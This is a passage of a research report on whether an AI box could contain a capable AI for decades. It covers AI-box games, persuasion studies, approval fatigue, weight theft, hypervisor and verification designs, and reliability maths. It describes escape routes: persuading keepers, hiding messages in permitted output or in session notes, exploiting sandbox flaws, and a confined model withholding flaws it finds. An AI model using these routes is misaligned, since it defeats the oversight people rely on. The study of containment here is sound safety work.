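Yudkowsky began his role-plays in response to people who said they could always refuse to release an AI. In March 2002 he played the AI in a private online chat, with Nathan Russell as the gatekeeper. David McFadzean was the gatekeeper in a second game that July. Each game had to last at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the AI stayed in. Both gatekeepers let it out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for much higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

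After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules. The AI player may lie but may not offer real-world rewards or threats. A release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out, not if they are tricked into it. The gatekeeper decides alone, and the AI player makes up the results of any test the gatekeeper asks for. Neither player may reveal their conversation unless both agree.

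Others have since played, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a less enjoyable experience playing the AI.

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is fair. The gatekeepers volunteered, so the five games were not a random sample. Even if they had been, three releases would be consistent with a true release rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The conversations were also kept secret, so outsiders cannot check why three of the gatekeepers gave in. A gatekeeper who wanted the public to take the danger seriously had a reason to lose that a real gatekeeper would not have.

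If the players reported honestly, the games show that some people who expect to refuse will change their minds within hours. They are weak evidence of how often this would happen with a real AI, which could be more persuasive than Yudkowsky but would face keepers with much more to lose.

### What persuasion experiments measure

Controlled experiments give much better evidence about persuasion in general. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at AISI, Oxford and other institutions ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person trying to change their view, and rated it again.

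The AI systems shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap. In the fourth experiment, people could give up to £1 to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

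The advantage seems to come from the amount of information an AI can supply. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Keepers could impose the same limit, but they would still be arguing with something as persuasive as a champion debater. They also could not rely on spotting false claims, since people in the experiments were almost as likely to think their partner had lied when the claims were accurate as when they were false.

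Other experiments found similar effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which four AI models moved opinion on immigration by an average of 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 in the human condition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that an AI conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effects on opinions and behaviour were unrelated across conditions, so asking keepers whether they still distrust the model might not identify those who would act for it.

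Checking transcripts for manipulative language may not work well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model generally changed beliefs about public policy and investments more than static information cards did, but the results for health were mixed. How often it used tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear did not consistently predict whether it succeeded.

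None of these experiments involved trained keepers deciding whether to open a box. The participants were mostly paid online volunteers with little at stake, and changing someone's opinion about housing is easier than getting them to break a security rule. The AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. But a keeper might talk to the same system every working day, and nobody has tested whether months of conversation would sustain or increase the effect.

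Training should help somewhat. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a short warning roughly halved the AI's persuasive effect in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Telling people which way the AI would argue gave no significant extra protection.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a less encouraging result from a trial of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong AI advice scored 14 points lower on diagnosis than those who received correct advice. Because no group worked without AI, part of that gap may come from losing useful help rather than believing the errors.

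A rule that two people must approve any release protects best if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each person would approve 1% of harmful requests. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve one harmful request in 10,000. If hearing the same argument made the second person approve half of the harmful requests that the first approved, the rate would be one in 200.

Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) write in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that researchers have acknowledged this threat but not yet studied it systematically, and that experts disagree about how effective AI persuasion would be in different settings.

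### How keepers loosen the rules themselves

An AI system does not have to persuade the people containing it to give it more access if they already want to. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, used to ask its users by default to approve risky steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approved 97% of the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let Claude Code run some commands without asking.

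Most of those requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Still, at these rates a two-person rule would miss most dangerous requests. Two reviewers who each independently catch 13.6% of them would together catch only about 25%, and at the later rate of 5% they would catch less than 10%. Requiring two signatures helps only if the people signing still read the requests, and keepers who face hundreds a week may not.

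Anthropic responded by making an automated check the default, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reported that business users who adopted the check completed about 25% more code changes. The check is probably safer than an inattentive person, but it also lets the system do more on its own. Keepers of a dangerous AI would face the same commercial pressure, and an AI that checks another AI may share its weaknesses.

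The sociologist Diane Vaughan has described how exceptions become routine even in organisations that take safety seriously. Her *System Effects* compares the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding seals in the booster rockets and that foam was breaking off the fuel tank. Each safe return made these problems seem more acceptable, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam had come off one part of the tank on 10% of the flights for which visible evidence existed.

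NASA did not hide these problems from its reviewers, but the formal review before each launch depended on information and analysis from the project teams whose judgement it was meant to test, so the reviewers kept confirming the teams' conclusions. A containment team could repeat this pattern with an alarm that goes off every month and is never followed by harm. Its outside auditors would see a long list of alarms that the team had correctly closed.

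Vaughan also documents a loss of expertise. Before Challenger, NASA cut its safety staff and gave more work to contractors, which left many of its own technical experts supervising contracts. After the accident, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority over all its safety staff. NASA created the office, but its centres kept their own safety organisations, whose funding came from the activities they oversaw. Later political and budget decisions by the White House and Congress undermined other reforms. Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost Columbia for similar organisational reasons.

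Lost knowledge can also leave a known flaw unrepaired. Bernstein left flaws in qmail unfixed because he relied on a memory limit, which later packagers did not always keep. People maintaining a box for thirty years would inherit many such decisions and would need to know the reasons for them.

### What high-containment laboratories show

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens still have accidents, despite sealed rooms, trained staff and decades of experience. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that counted 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Procedural errors by staff accounted for 69.3%.

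Most containment failures go no further than the laboratory. American laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved an infection, and none of these was fatal or spread to another person.

The exceptions include the virus that causes SARS, which escaped from high-containment laboratories six times. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that one escape was from a laboratory in Taipei with the highest safety rating and four were from a single laboratory in Beijing. In Singapore, a student caught SARS from contaminated samples while working on a different virus. Investigators found poor records, missing or defective equipment and too little training.

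Annual risk estimates for these laboratories vary enormously. The table shows the risk over thirty years, calculated from figures in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*. The last two rows are official estimates for the same planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas.

| Laboratory | Estimated chance of escape per year | Chance of no escape in thirty years |
|---|---|---|
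| High-containment laboratory, based on US government data | 0.2% | 94% |
| Kansas laboratory, first estimate | 2.4% | 48% |
| Kansas laboratory, revised estimate | About 0.002% | 99.9% |

The first row is fairly encouraging, since 0.2% is only twice the maximum annual hazard acceptable for a thirty-year AI box. But the two Kansas estimates differ by a factor of about 1,000. The National Research Council reviewed both and thought the real risk could be well above the first estimate. It criticised the second for "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates". An AI company that calculates its own containment risk would have the same incentive to be optimistic.

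The comparison has an important flaw, because a pathogen does not plan. It cannot wait for a filter to break, learn which technician skips a check or ask for better conditions. The laboratory figures measure carelessness that no intelligent opponent was exploiting, so a capable AI that wanted to get out would probably escape more often than a virus would, even if the staff were equally careful.

An AI is in some ways easier to contain than a virus. A virus can leave a laboratory unnoticed inside an infected worker and multiply without any equipment, whereas a copied model needs suitable computers to run. But laboratory staff have a personal reason to be careful, since they are usually the first to fall ill, while people who work with a helpful AI every day may never feel afraid of it.

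### Nuclear material and changes of government

Nuclear security is a closer comparison for theft, because thieves plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recorded 4,626 incidents of nuclear or other radioactive material outside regulatory control from 1993 to 2025, of which 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use (*IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material*, Physics Today, 2026). ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026) adds that 730 of the incidents were thefts or attempted thefts, and that thieves usually kept what they stole.

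These numbers cover medical and industrial material as well as anything usable in a weapon. They also depend on voluntary reports from 145 states, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). About 55% of the thefts happened in transit. There are some 20 million shipments a year, so if that number has stayed constant, roughly one theft in transit was reported for every 1.6 million shipments. Even if many thefts went unreported, this suggests that institutions can move dangerous material across a boundary very reliably.

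Nuclear custody has also survived a change of government. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons were in four newly independent countries, and moving all the warheads to Russia took until 1996. An AI company is much more likely than a nuclear state to disappear within thirty years. If one did, a buyer, a bankruptcy court or a new government would decide whether to keep paying for the box, and might see the model mainly as an asset to use.

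Nuclear material is in some respects easier to guard than an AI system. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and notice that some is missing, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place. A government can also lock a warhead away for decades and still get deterrence from it, whereas an AI without any input or output is of no use to anyone.

### Theft from outside

Stealing the model's weights would defeat the box whatever the AI inside wanted. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a report on protecting weights, and noted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly (a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024). Meta had shared its model with approved researchers, and somebody posted it online within about a week.

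Stealing a model is financially attractive because the thief avoids the cost of training it. RAND cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a copied model costs a fraction of a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). However, large models are slow to copy because their weights take up terabytes.

Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, lists 38 distinct types of attack and five security levels in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 1 should stop amateurs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first version of a detailed standard, defines Level 5 as security that should plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

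In 2025 AI companies were far from that level. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report which concluded that neither data centres nor AI laboratories could prevent a state from stealing model weights. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that the market may not correct this, because a company suffers only part of the harm if somebody steals its model, and it loses ground to competitors if it alone pays for much better security.

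Insiders are a particular problem over decades, because staff turnover keeps increasing the number of people who have had access. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people can reach the weights and two of them are replaced each year. Over thirty years, 80 people will have had access. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of ever stealing a copy, the chance of at least one theft would be about 8%, well above the 3% total that a hazard of 0.1% a year allows. The motive to steal may weaken as newer models make the old one obsolete, unless it has a dangerous ability that most newer models lack.

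RAND has since made a more specific proposal in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), which describes Level 5 buildings for running finished models, with strictly separated systems and hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. RAND says proven technology is enough to build them now. Because the software would be fixed and the buildings would have limited connections and few visitors, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects rather than general use. They would suit one sealed model much better than a company's fleet of models in everyday use.

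Even perfect security for a model's weights would not contain the knowledge of how to build it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considers how to protect the techniques behind advanced models, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. RAND calls these insights "far harder to contain" than weights. Some protective measures would restrict remote work and travel, and others might need government support and years of preparation. Former employees keep what they know, and over thirty years some of them could help build a similar model that is not contained.

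## What would a box built to last require?

Each published design for a stronger box focuses on one part of the problem. Guillotine changes the hardware, containment verification formally verifies the software that carries out a model's requests, and Amazon already runs a partly verified hypervisor in its cloud. Operators would have to maintain any of these for decades, and much of that maintenance makes the AI slower or less useful.

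### A hypervisor with its own processors

An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as its guests, so a guest may detect traces of the hypervisor's work in the caches and predictors. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposed giving the model and the hypervisor separate cores and memory. The design is meant to contain a finished model that studies its box to learn how to get out.

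The model's cores are not wired to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model's cores, inspect and change their memory, clear their caches and cut their power. They can also prevent the model from adding new code while it runs, which is meant to stop it from improving itself. To use a network, a disk or a graphics processor, the model writes a request in a shared area of memory, which a hypervisor core examines before acting on it.

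The design also includes the building, and has six levels of isolation:

1. Standard: the model works normally through monitored channels.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts the model's inputs or outputs, or records more of what it does.
3. Severed: the model loses all its channels but stays switched on so that staff can examine it.
4. Offline: the machines lose power, and switches physically disconnect their cables.
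5. Decapitation: the cables are damaged, so somebody must replace them before the model can run again.
6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines.

Five of seven administrators must agree to loosen the isolation, while any three can tighten it. A model would have to persuade five of them to get more freedom, and the same number to stop the others from tightening the isolation. The hypervisor can tighten the isolation by itself but can't loosen it.

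Mickens and colleagues rely on a detector to recognise dangerous behaviour, but they treat it as a black box and only sketch how it might work. This is a serious gap, because the stricter levels are of little use if nothing triggers them. They also describe no prototype and report no measurements. Graphics processors do most of a large model's computation, and every request to one would pass through a hypervisor core, so the slowdown could be large. Mickens and colleagues expect higher running costs. They want the law to require such a hypervisor for the riskiest models and to reduce liability for companies that follow the rules.

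Part of this idea is already in commercial use. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, Amazon's cloud never lets two customers' virtual machines share a core's threads or its smaller caches.

After Schneier (2025) described Guillotine on a security blog in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, readers raised several objections. One argued that any channel able to carry useful information can also carry hidden messages, and that designers cannot defend against undiscovered kinds of flaw. Separate cores do not solve the first problem, because the model's permitted output still has to leave the box. Another reader wanted such an AI behind an air gap from the start. A third predicted that people would, out of laziness, let the AI run its own containment, which seems plausible given how quickly Claude Code users stopped approving its actions one by one.

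*On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* (2025) argues that no hypervisor can be both undetectable and free of overhead. Guillotine does not need to be either. It is meant to hide how its hypervisor works, and the hypervisor identifies itself to other computers on the network.

### Proving what a model's requests can do

Containment verification needs no special hardware. *Containment Verification* treats the model as a procedure with unknown contents that may return any action. The proof must show that for every action the surrounding software accepts, the software's response obeys the keepers' policy.

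Suppose the model that repairs old engineering software has three rules. It may read files only in the folder for the current job, use only a compiler and a test runner, and take at most 50 steps. If the model requests the faulty program in that folder, the software that handles its requests reads the file. If the model requests a password file stored elsewhere, tries to send an email, or attempts a 51st step, that software does nothing.

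The proof works by induction. At the start, the software has done nothing, so it has broken no rule. The verifier then shows, for every type of action, that if the software has followed the rules so far, it will still have followed them after that action. The software therefore follows the rules for any sequence of requests, including one that a superintelligence chose. The published proof covers three similar rules for PocketFlow, a very small framework for building AI agents. PocketFlow accepts four types of action.

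In this example, most of the remaining danger comes from the test runner. The proof shows that the model used a permitted tool, but the program that tool runs could still attack the kernel. *Containment Verification* acknowledges that if the permitted actions include a general command line, the guarantee is only as strong as the command line's restrictions. A model that only reads files could have a strong guarantee, but one that writes and runs programs would also need a sandbox.

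The guarantee also leaves out several other problems:

- An effect may bypass the proved software altogether, for instance through a fault in the kernel or the processor.
- Information may leak through timing.
- The corrected program may contain a deliberate flaw, or the model may persuade somebody to break a rule.
- The policy may omit something important, or may be true only because it has nothing to check.

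The last problem occurred in testing, where AI agents wrote the specifications and proofs, using between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens per run. The template they filled in had no field for the documents that one example program could open. When an agent could see the program's code, it left the nearest equivalent field empty, so the rule about that field was true because the list was always empty. The specification still passed all three automatic quality checks.

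Airlock's hardware separation could help ensure that every effect passes through the policing software. Abdollahi and colleagues tested it on a development board because no processor with the required features was on sale yet. An average task took 91 seconds instead of 86, and keeping a tamper-proof log outside the machine added another 4%. Large data transfers between the two virtual machines ran at less than half their normal speed. These slowdowns seem acceptable for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model to answer. But the model ran on OpenAI's servers, so the prototype confined the agent's programs and did not protect the model's weights.

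### Checking the code that people already use

Few sandboxes have been proven secure, but automatic tools can search them for particular mistakes before anyone puts a model inside. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) proposes doing this for arithmetic errors. Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits. Eight bits can only represent numbers up to 255, so 200 + 100 comes out as 44. A program that uses such a result to decide how much memory it may access can become insecure.

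Blain's tool turns a suspicious calculation into a logical formula and passes it to Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying the formula. If Z3 finds inputs that cause an error, developers can examine them. If it shows that no such inputs exist, the calculation is safe as modelled. The tool found suspicious arithmetic in two of NASA's flight-software frameworks and two other widely used programs, including the encryption library wolfSSL, whose developers confirmed and fixed the problem.

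Blain, whose company develops the tool, acknowledges that it covers only a few kinds of flaw and analyses simplified versions of the code, and that nobody has measured how often it raises false alarms on large programs. Blain argues that it could have caught the flaw that let Mythos Preview escape in April, but only if that flaw was of a kind the tool covers, which Anthropic has not confirmed. The check looks worth running, but a clean result would rule out only a small part of what could go wrong.

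Amazon has gone much further with the Nitro Isolation Engine, which became generally available in June (InfoQ, 2026). Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that engineers moved the code that separates virtual machines out of the main hypervisor and into a small, separate program. The main hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it must now call the isolation engine to perform any operation that touches a customer's data.

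Saidi reports in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs establish that the code matches its specification, keeps each virtual machine's data private and unaltered, and has no memory errors or crashes. The proofs cover the main operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and assume that the compiler and hardware work correctly. Chong, Dockins and colleagues list the simulated interrupt controller and the management of attached devices among the parts still to be verified. This remaining work is important because devices and interrupts have been common sources of flaws in other hypervisors.

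Amazon's engine runs on processors with 192 cores, whereas seL4's proofs cover only one core. But these are general-purpose processors, and large models usually run on graphics processors, so keepers could more easily use the engine to confine the programs a model writes than to confine the model itself. Amazon also plans to let outsiders inspect the source code and proofs, which would make its claims easier to trust.

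### Maintenance over thirty years

The table lists six ways to maintain a box, with the kind of erosion each one slows and its main cost in usefulness.

| Measure | Erosion it slows | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal function | Flaws accumulating in software | Fewer tools and features |
| Diverse, independent layers | Single flaws that defeat several barriers | Slower work and more products to maintain |
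| Scheduled hardware replacement | Wear, and old chips that no longer receive fixes | Interruptions while staff check new equipment |
| Re-proving after each change | Changes that invalidate a proof | Later patches and upgrades |
| A fresh environment for each task | Hidden changes and stored information | Loss of earlier work and memory |
| Detection and fast shutdown | Small breaches growing into large ones | False alarms that stop useful work |

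Keepers can often shrink the trusted code without restricting the AI, as Amazon did by leaving scheduling and other features in the main hypervisor. Restricting what the AI can do has greater drawbacks. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes building limits on a model's performance into the chip, where software cannot remove them. Such a limit might still hold after the model took over its host, but it would also slow legitimate work.

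An extra layer can add little delay. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes using gVisor, which intercepts a container's requests so that fewer of them reach the host's kernel. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the AI model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Programs that constantly make requests to the kernel would slow down more. Staffing is probably a larger burden of using diverse components than delay, since a box with two kernels and two makes of processor needs people who understand all four.

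*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes confining many different superintelligences separately, and acknowledges that this raises the risk that at least one will escape. It leaves the question of how to engineer the boxes to others.

Replacing hardware on a schedule lets keepers test the new machines before the old ones fail, but also gives somebody a chance to supply altered chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how inspectors could remove a chip's layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so they can check only a sample. If one chip in a batch of 100 had been altered, inspecting five at random would find it only 5% of the time.

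Blain notes that patches can introduce new flaws, so keepers should repeat their checks after every change. A computer can recheck an existing proof without help, but somebody has to extend the proof when the code gains new features. Mulligan (2025) reported in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that Amazon's models and proofs were about 260,000 lines long in December 2025, and by the following June they had reached 330,000. Some of that growth came from extending the proofs to more of a young project's code, so it does not show how much work a finished system would need each year.

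*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends deleting each sandbox at the end of a session, because one that persists can carry contamination to the next user. Deletion also removes any hidden files or altered programs, as long as nothing has reached the host or the hardware. It causes the most difficulty on long projects. A model that spent months repairing a large program would have to start again each session or receive notes from earlier ones, in which it could hide instructions to itself.

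For detection, keepers want evidence that survives even if the monitor is compromised. Before Airlock opens a new secure web connection, it sends a record of the connection to a ledger on another machine, which adds about a quarter of a second. Guillotine's hypervisor and control console exchange regular signals, and if these stop, the system goes offline. This is a sensible default, but one accidental signal failure a year would cause thirty needless shutdowns over thirty years, and staff might be tempted to relax the rule.

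*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) suggests putting one sandbox inside another and giving the AI the goal of shutting itself down. Only a dangerously capable system should be able to leave the inner sandbox, and once out, it would find a simple, fast way to switch itself off. If the inner sandbox weakened over the years, the system would shut down too easily instead of escaping. This depends on the AI really having that goal, and developers cannot yet be sure they can give it that goal.

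### Can defenders repair flaws faster than a confined AI finds them?

People who think defenders can win point out that defenders choose the design, have the source code and can search it for flaws before the AI is placed in the box. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, and AI has already made proofs much easier to produce. *Containment Verification* adds that its guarantee does not weaken as the model becomes more capable. An attacker has to find a gap between the specification and the running system, and engineers can look for those gaps and close them.

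The case against lasting containment assumes that every sufficiently complex system has a critical flaw and that a superintelligent agent will find it, a premise discussed in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). This premise is too strong for a few thousand lines of formally verified code, which may have no flaws, but it is more convincing for a whole box, including its processors, firmware, drivers and staff. Abdollahi and colleagues note that agents have already escaped from ordinary processes, containers and virtual machines.

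One of Schneier's readers argued in 2025 that AI would be easier to keep out than human hackers, because it could only recombine known attacks and not discover unknown flaws. Mythos Preview has since found such flaws in every major operating system and browser, which makes that argument hard to defend.

A simple model shows why both sides can be right about different boxes. Suppose that a box has *n* flaws, each sufficient for an escape, and that defenders find any given flaw *r* times as fast as the confined system does. If the two search independently and defenders repair each flaw as soon as they find it, the defenders' chance of finding every flaw first is (*r*/(*r* + 1))^*n*. With *r* = 100, that chance is 99% for one flaw, 91% for ten and 37% for a hundred. For a 97% chance, defenders would need to be about 32 times as fast with one flaw and about 3,300 times as fast with a hundred.

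The number of flaws includes any that patches and new features add over the thirty years. A small, frozen box therefore gives defenders a much better chance than a company's fleet, which changes every week. Defenders could improve their chances further by first having a copy of the model search the box for flaws, since the copy would probably find many of the same ones as the original. But a model trying to escape might not report everything it found.

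Repairs also take time. Keepers who learn of a processor flaw may have to wait months for the manufacturer's fix, and some hardware flaws are never fixed. They could switch the AI off while they waited, but they would have to be willing to do without it.

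## How can the chance of holding for decades be estimated?

Anyone deciding whether to build a box, or whether to switch off the AI inside it while waiting for a repair, needs some idea of how likely the box is to hold. Nobody has kept a capable AI in a box for thirty years, so any estimate has to come from a mathematical model. The calculation is easy once the hazard rate is known, but that rate is hard to determine, and testing can establish much less about it than people tend to expect.

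### From a yearly hazard to a thirty-year chance

Let *h*(*t*) be the hazard rate at time *t*. The chance that the box is still holding after *T* years is

*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫ *h*(*t*) d*t*), with the integral running from 0 to *T*.

The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period. If the hazard is constant, the formula becomes exp(−*hT*), which for small hazards is almost the same as multiplying the yearly chances of survival together.

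| Constant hazard per year | Chance of lasting 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 0.35% | 97% | 90% | 84% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 5% | 61% | 22% | 8% |
| 20% | 14% | 0.2% | Almost nil |

For containment to have a 90% chance of lasting thirty years, the risk of failure must be about 0.35% a year. That target is easier to meet than the 0.1% a year needed for a 97% chance, but it may be too lenient if the AI could do enormous damage.

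In practice the keepers won't know the hazard. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes a system's real chance of failure, which assessors generally cannot know, from the probability they assign based on their evidence. Suppose the keepers think a box is equally likely to have a hazard of 0.1% or 5% a year. Their estimate of its chance of lasting thirty years is the average of 97% and 22%, or about 60%. If it then holds for fifteen years, the lower hazard becomes more likely, and their estimate of its chance of lasting another thirty years rises to 73%, even though the box itself has not improved.

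### What a clean record can prove

As with seL4, fifteen years without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that a box's failure rate is below about 20% a year. At that rate, the chance of going fifteen years without a failure would be exp(−15 × 0.2), or about 5%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in a more useful form. They asked how long an observer who starts with no opinion should expect a program to keep working. If it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* is

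*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After fifteen clean years, containment has a one-in-two chance of lasting another fifteen and a one-in-three chance of lasting another thirty. A 90% chance of lasting thirty more years would require a record of 270 clean years.

Showing with 95% confidence that the hazard is no higher than 0.35% takes longer, about 850 failure-free years. A hundred identical boxes could accumulate that many in eight and a half years. But people or AI systems would have to attack all of them as hard as the confined AI will attack the real one, and a test of that length would not reveal failures from parts that wear out in the twentieth year.

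The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached similar conclusions about flight-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement of one failure in about ten billion hours. At that rate, testing a single copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. The target for an AI box is much easier, since 0.35% a year is about four failures in ten million hours, which Butler and Finelli would call moderate reliability. A hazard of 0.1% a year falls just short of what they call ultrareliability.

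Their analysis also suggests a way to speed up testing. The chance that software fails depends on how many inputs it handles, so testers can quickly cover years of use if the system receives few inputs. A confined AI limited to sending its gatekeeper program one request a day would send about 11,000 in thirty years. About 312,000 tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the gatekeeper has a 90% chance of handling all 11,000 correctly. At a tenth of a second each, those tests would take less than nine hours. This works only if the test requests resemble the real ones, and a confined AI could spend a year working out a request that the testers never tried.

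Other evidence can make up for a short record, but then most of the confidence comes from that evidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's general formula, an observer's earlier beliefs act rather like extra years without a failure. If operators trust a proof enough to give containment a 90% chance of holding for thirty years at the start, fifteen years without a failure might raise the chance of it holding for another thirty to only 90.5%.

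A good record for the method of construction also gives only limited assurance. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successful boxes, that is 86% for the sixth. This estimate assumes that the new box resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

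In 1993 they thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they could not name one such problem. The formally verified seL4 kernel is a reason to be more hopeful. Their deeper objection, which still applies to seL4, was that a proof is about a description of the system and its surroundings, and nobody can calculate the probability that the description is wrong.

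In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Ashmore also thinks quantifying reliability is unlikely to be practical in every case. A gatekeeper that accepts a few simple requests seems a much better candidate for this than a whole operating system.

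### Why searching for flaws pays off slowly

Keepers can lower the hazard by finding and repairing flaws. Engineers call this improvement reliability growth, and it usually slows down. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command-and-control system. The expected running time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and repairs, and 1,054 units after 130. Between those two points, the expected time grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

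Testers tend to find the most troublesome flaws first. Those that remain are harder to find, and removing one makes less difference. In data from some large systems, about a third of the flaws each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

The security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, applied this reasoning to attacks. After 100 hours of testing, testers have probably found a flaw that shows itself about once in ten hours, but not one that shows itself once in a thousand. Suppose there are about as many flaws in the range from 100 to 1,000 hours as in the range from 1,000 to 10,000, and so on up the scale. Adding up the flaws that remain after a testing time *t* gives a failure rate of approximately

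*K*/*t*,

where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. Doubling the total testing halves the failure rate.

For a box, one year of testing means as much searching for flaws as the confined AI could do in a year. If keepers test the box for *t*₀ such years beforehand, and repair every flaw as soon as anyone finds it, the chance of lasting *T* years is (*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *T*))^*K*. With *K* = 1, this matches Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a clean record, and a 90% chance of lasting thirty years again takes 270 years of testing. With code ten times worse (*K* = 10), it takes about 2,800 years.

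Defenders can make this more feasible by running many copies of a model at once. In principle, 270 copies could do the work in a year, but they would have to search in different places. Anderson notes that a program can seem very reliable to one tester and then quickly show several bugs when a second tester tries it. A newer model inside the box might likewise find flaws that the earlier copies missed.

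The main result of Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* is that making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally in the long run. If everyone gets a tool that works ten times as fast, attackers find the remaining flaws ten times as quickly. But defenders who have used the same tool for long enough will have removed many more of those flaws, and the two effects cancel out. Anderson first used this argument there, in a dispute over whether publishing a program's source code makes the program safer.

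Reaching the long run can take years. When a tool ten times as fast appears, the hazard in this model immediately rises tenfold. To bring it back to its old level, testers working at the same pace must use the new tool for 90% as long as they used the old one. Keepers who spent ten years testing with older models would need another nine years with the new one, unless they ran more copies.

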